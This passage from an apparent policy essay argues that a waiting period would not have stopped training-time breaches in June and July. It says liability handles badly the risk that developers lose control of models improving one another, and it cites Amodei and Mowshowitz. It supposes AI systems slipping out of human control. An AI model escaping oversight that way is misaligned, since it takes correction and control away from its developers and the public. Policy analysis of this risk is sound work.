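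A waiting period would also not have prevented the breaches of June and July. They happened during training and testing, when the clock would not yet have started or safety tests would still have been allowed. Breaches like these call for containment. The wait addresses the risk that developers lose control of a series of models that are improving one another, which liability handles particularly badly. The damage could exceed any company's assets, and a court might have no way to reverse it. This is one reason Amodei wants regulation in addition to liability. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) criticises much of Amodei's essay but agrees that liability alone is not enough.
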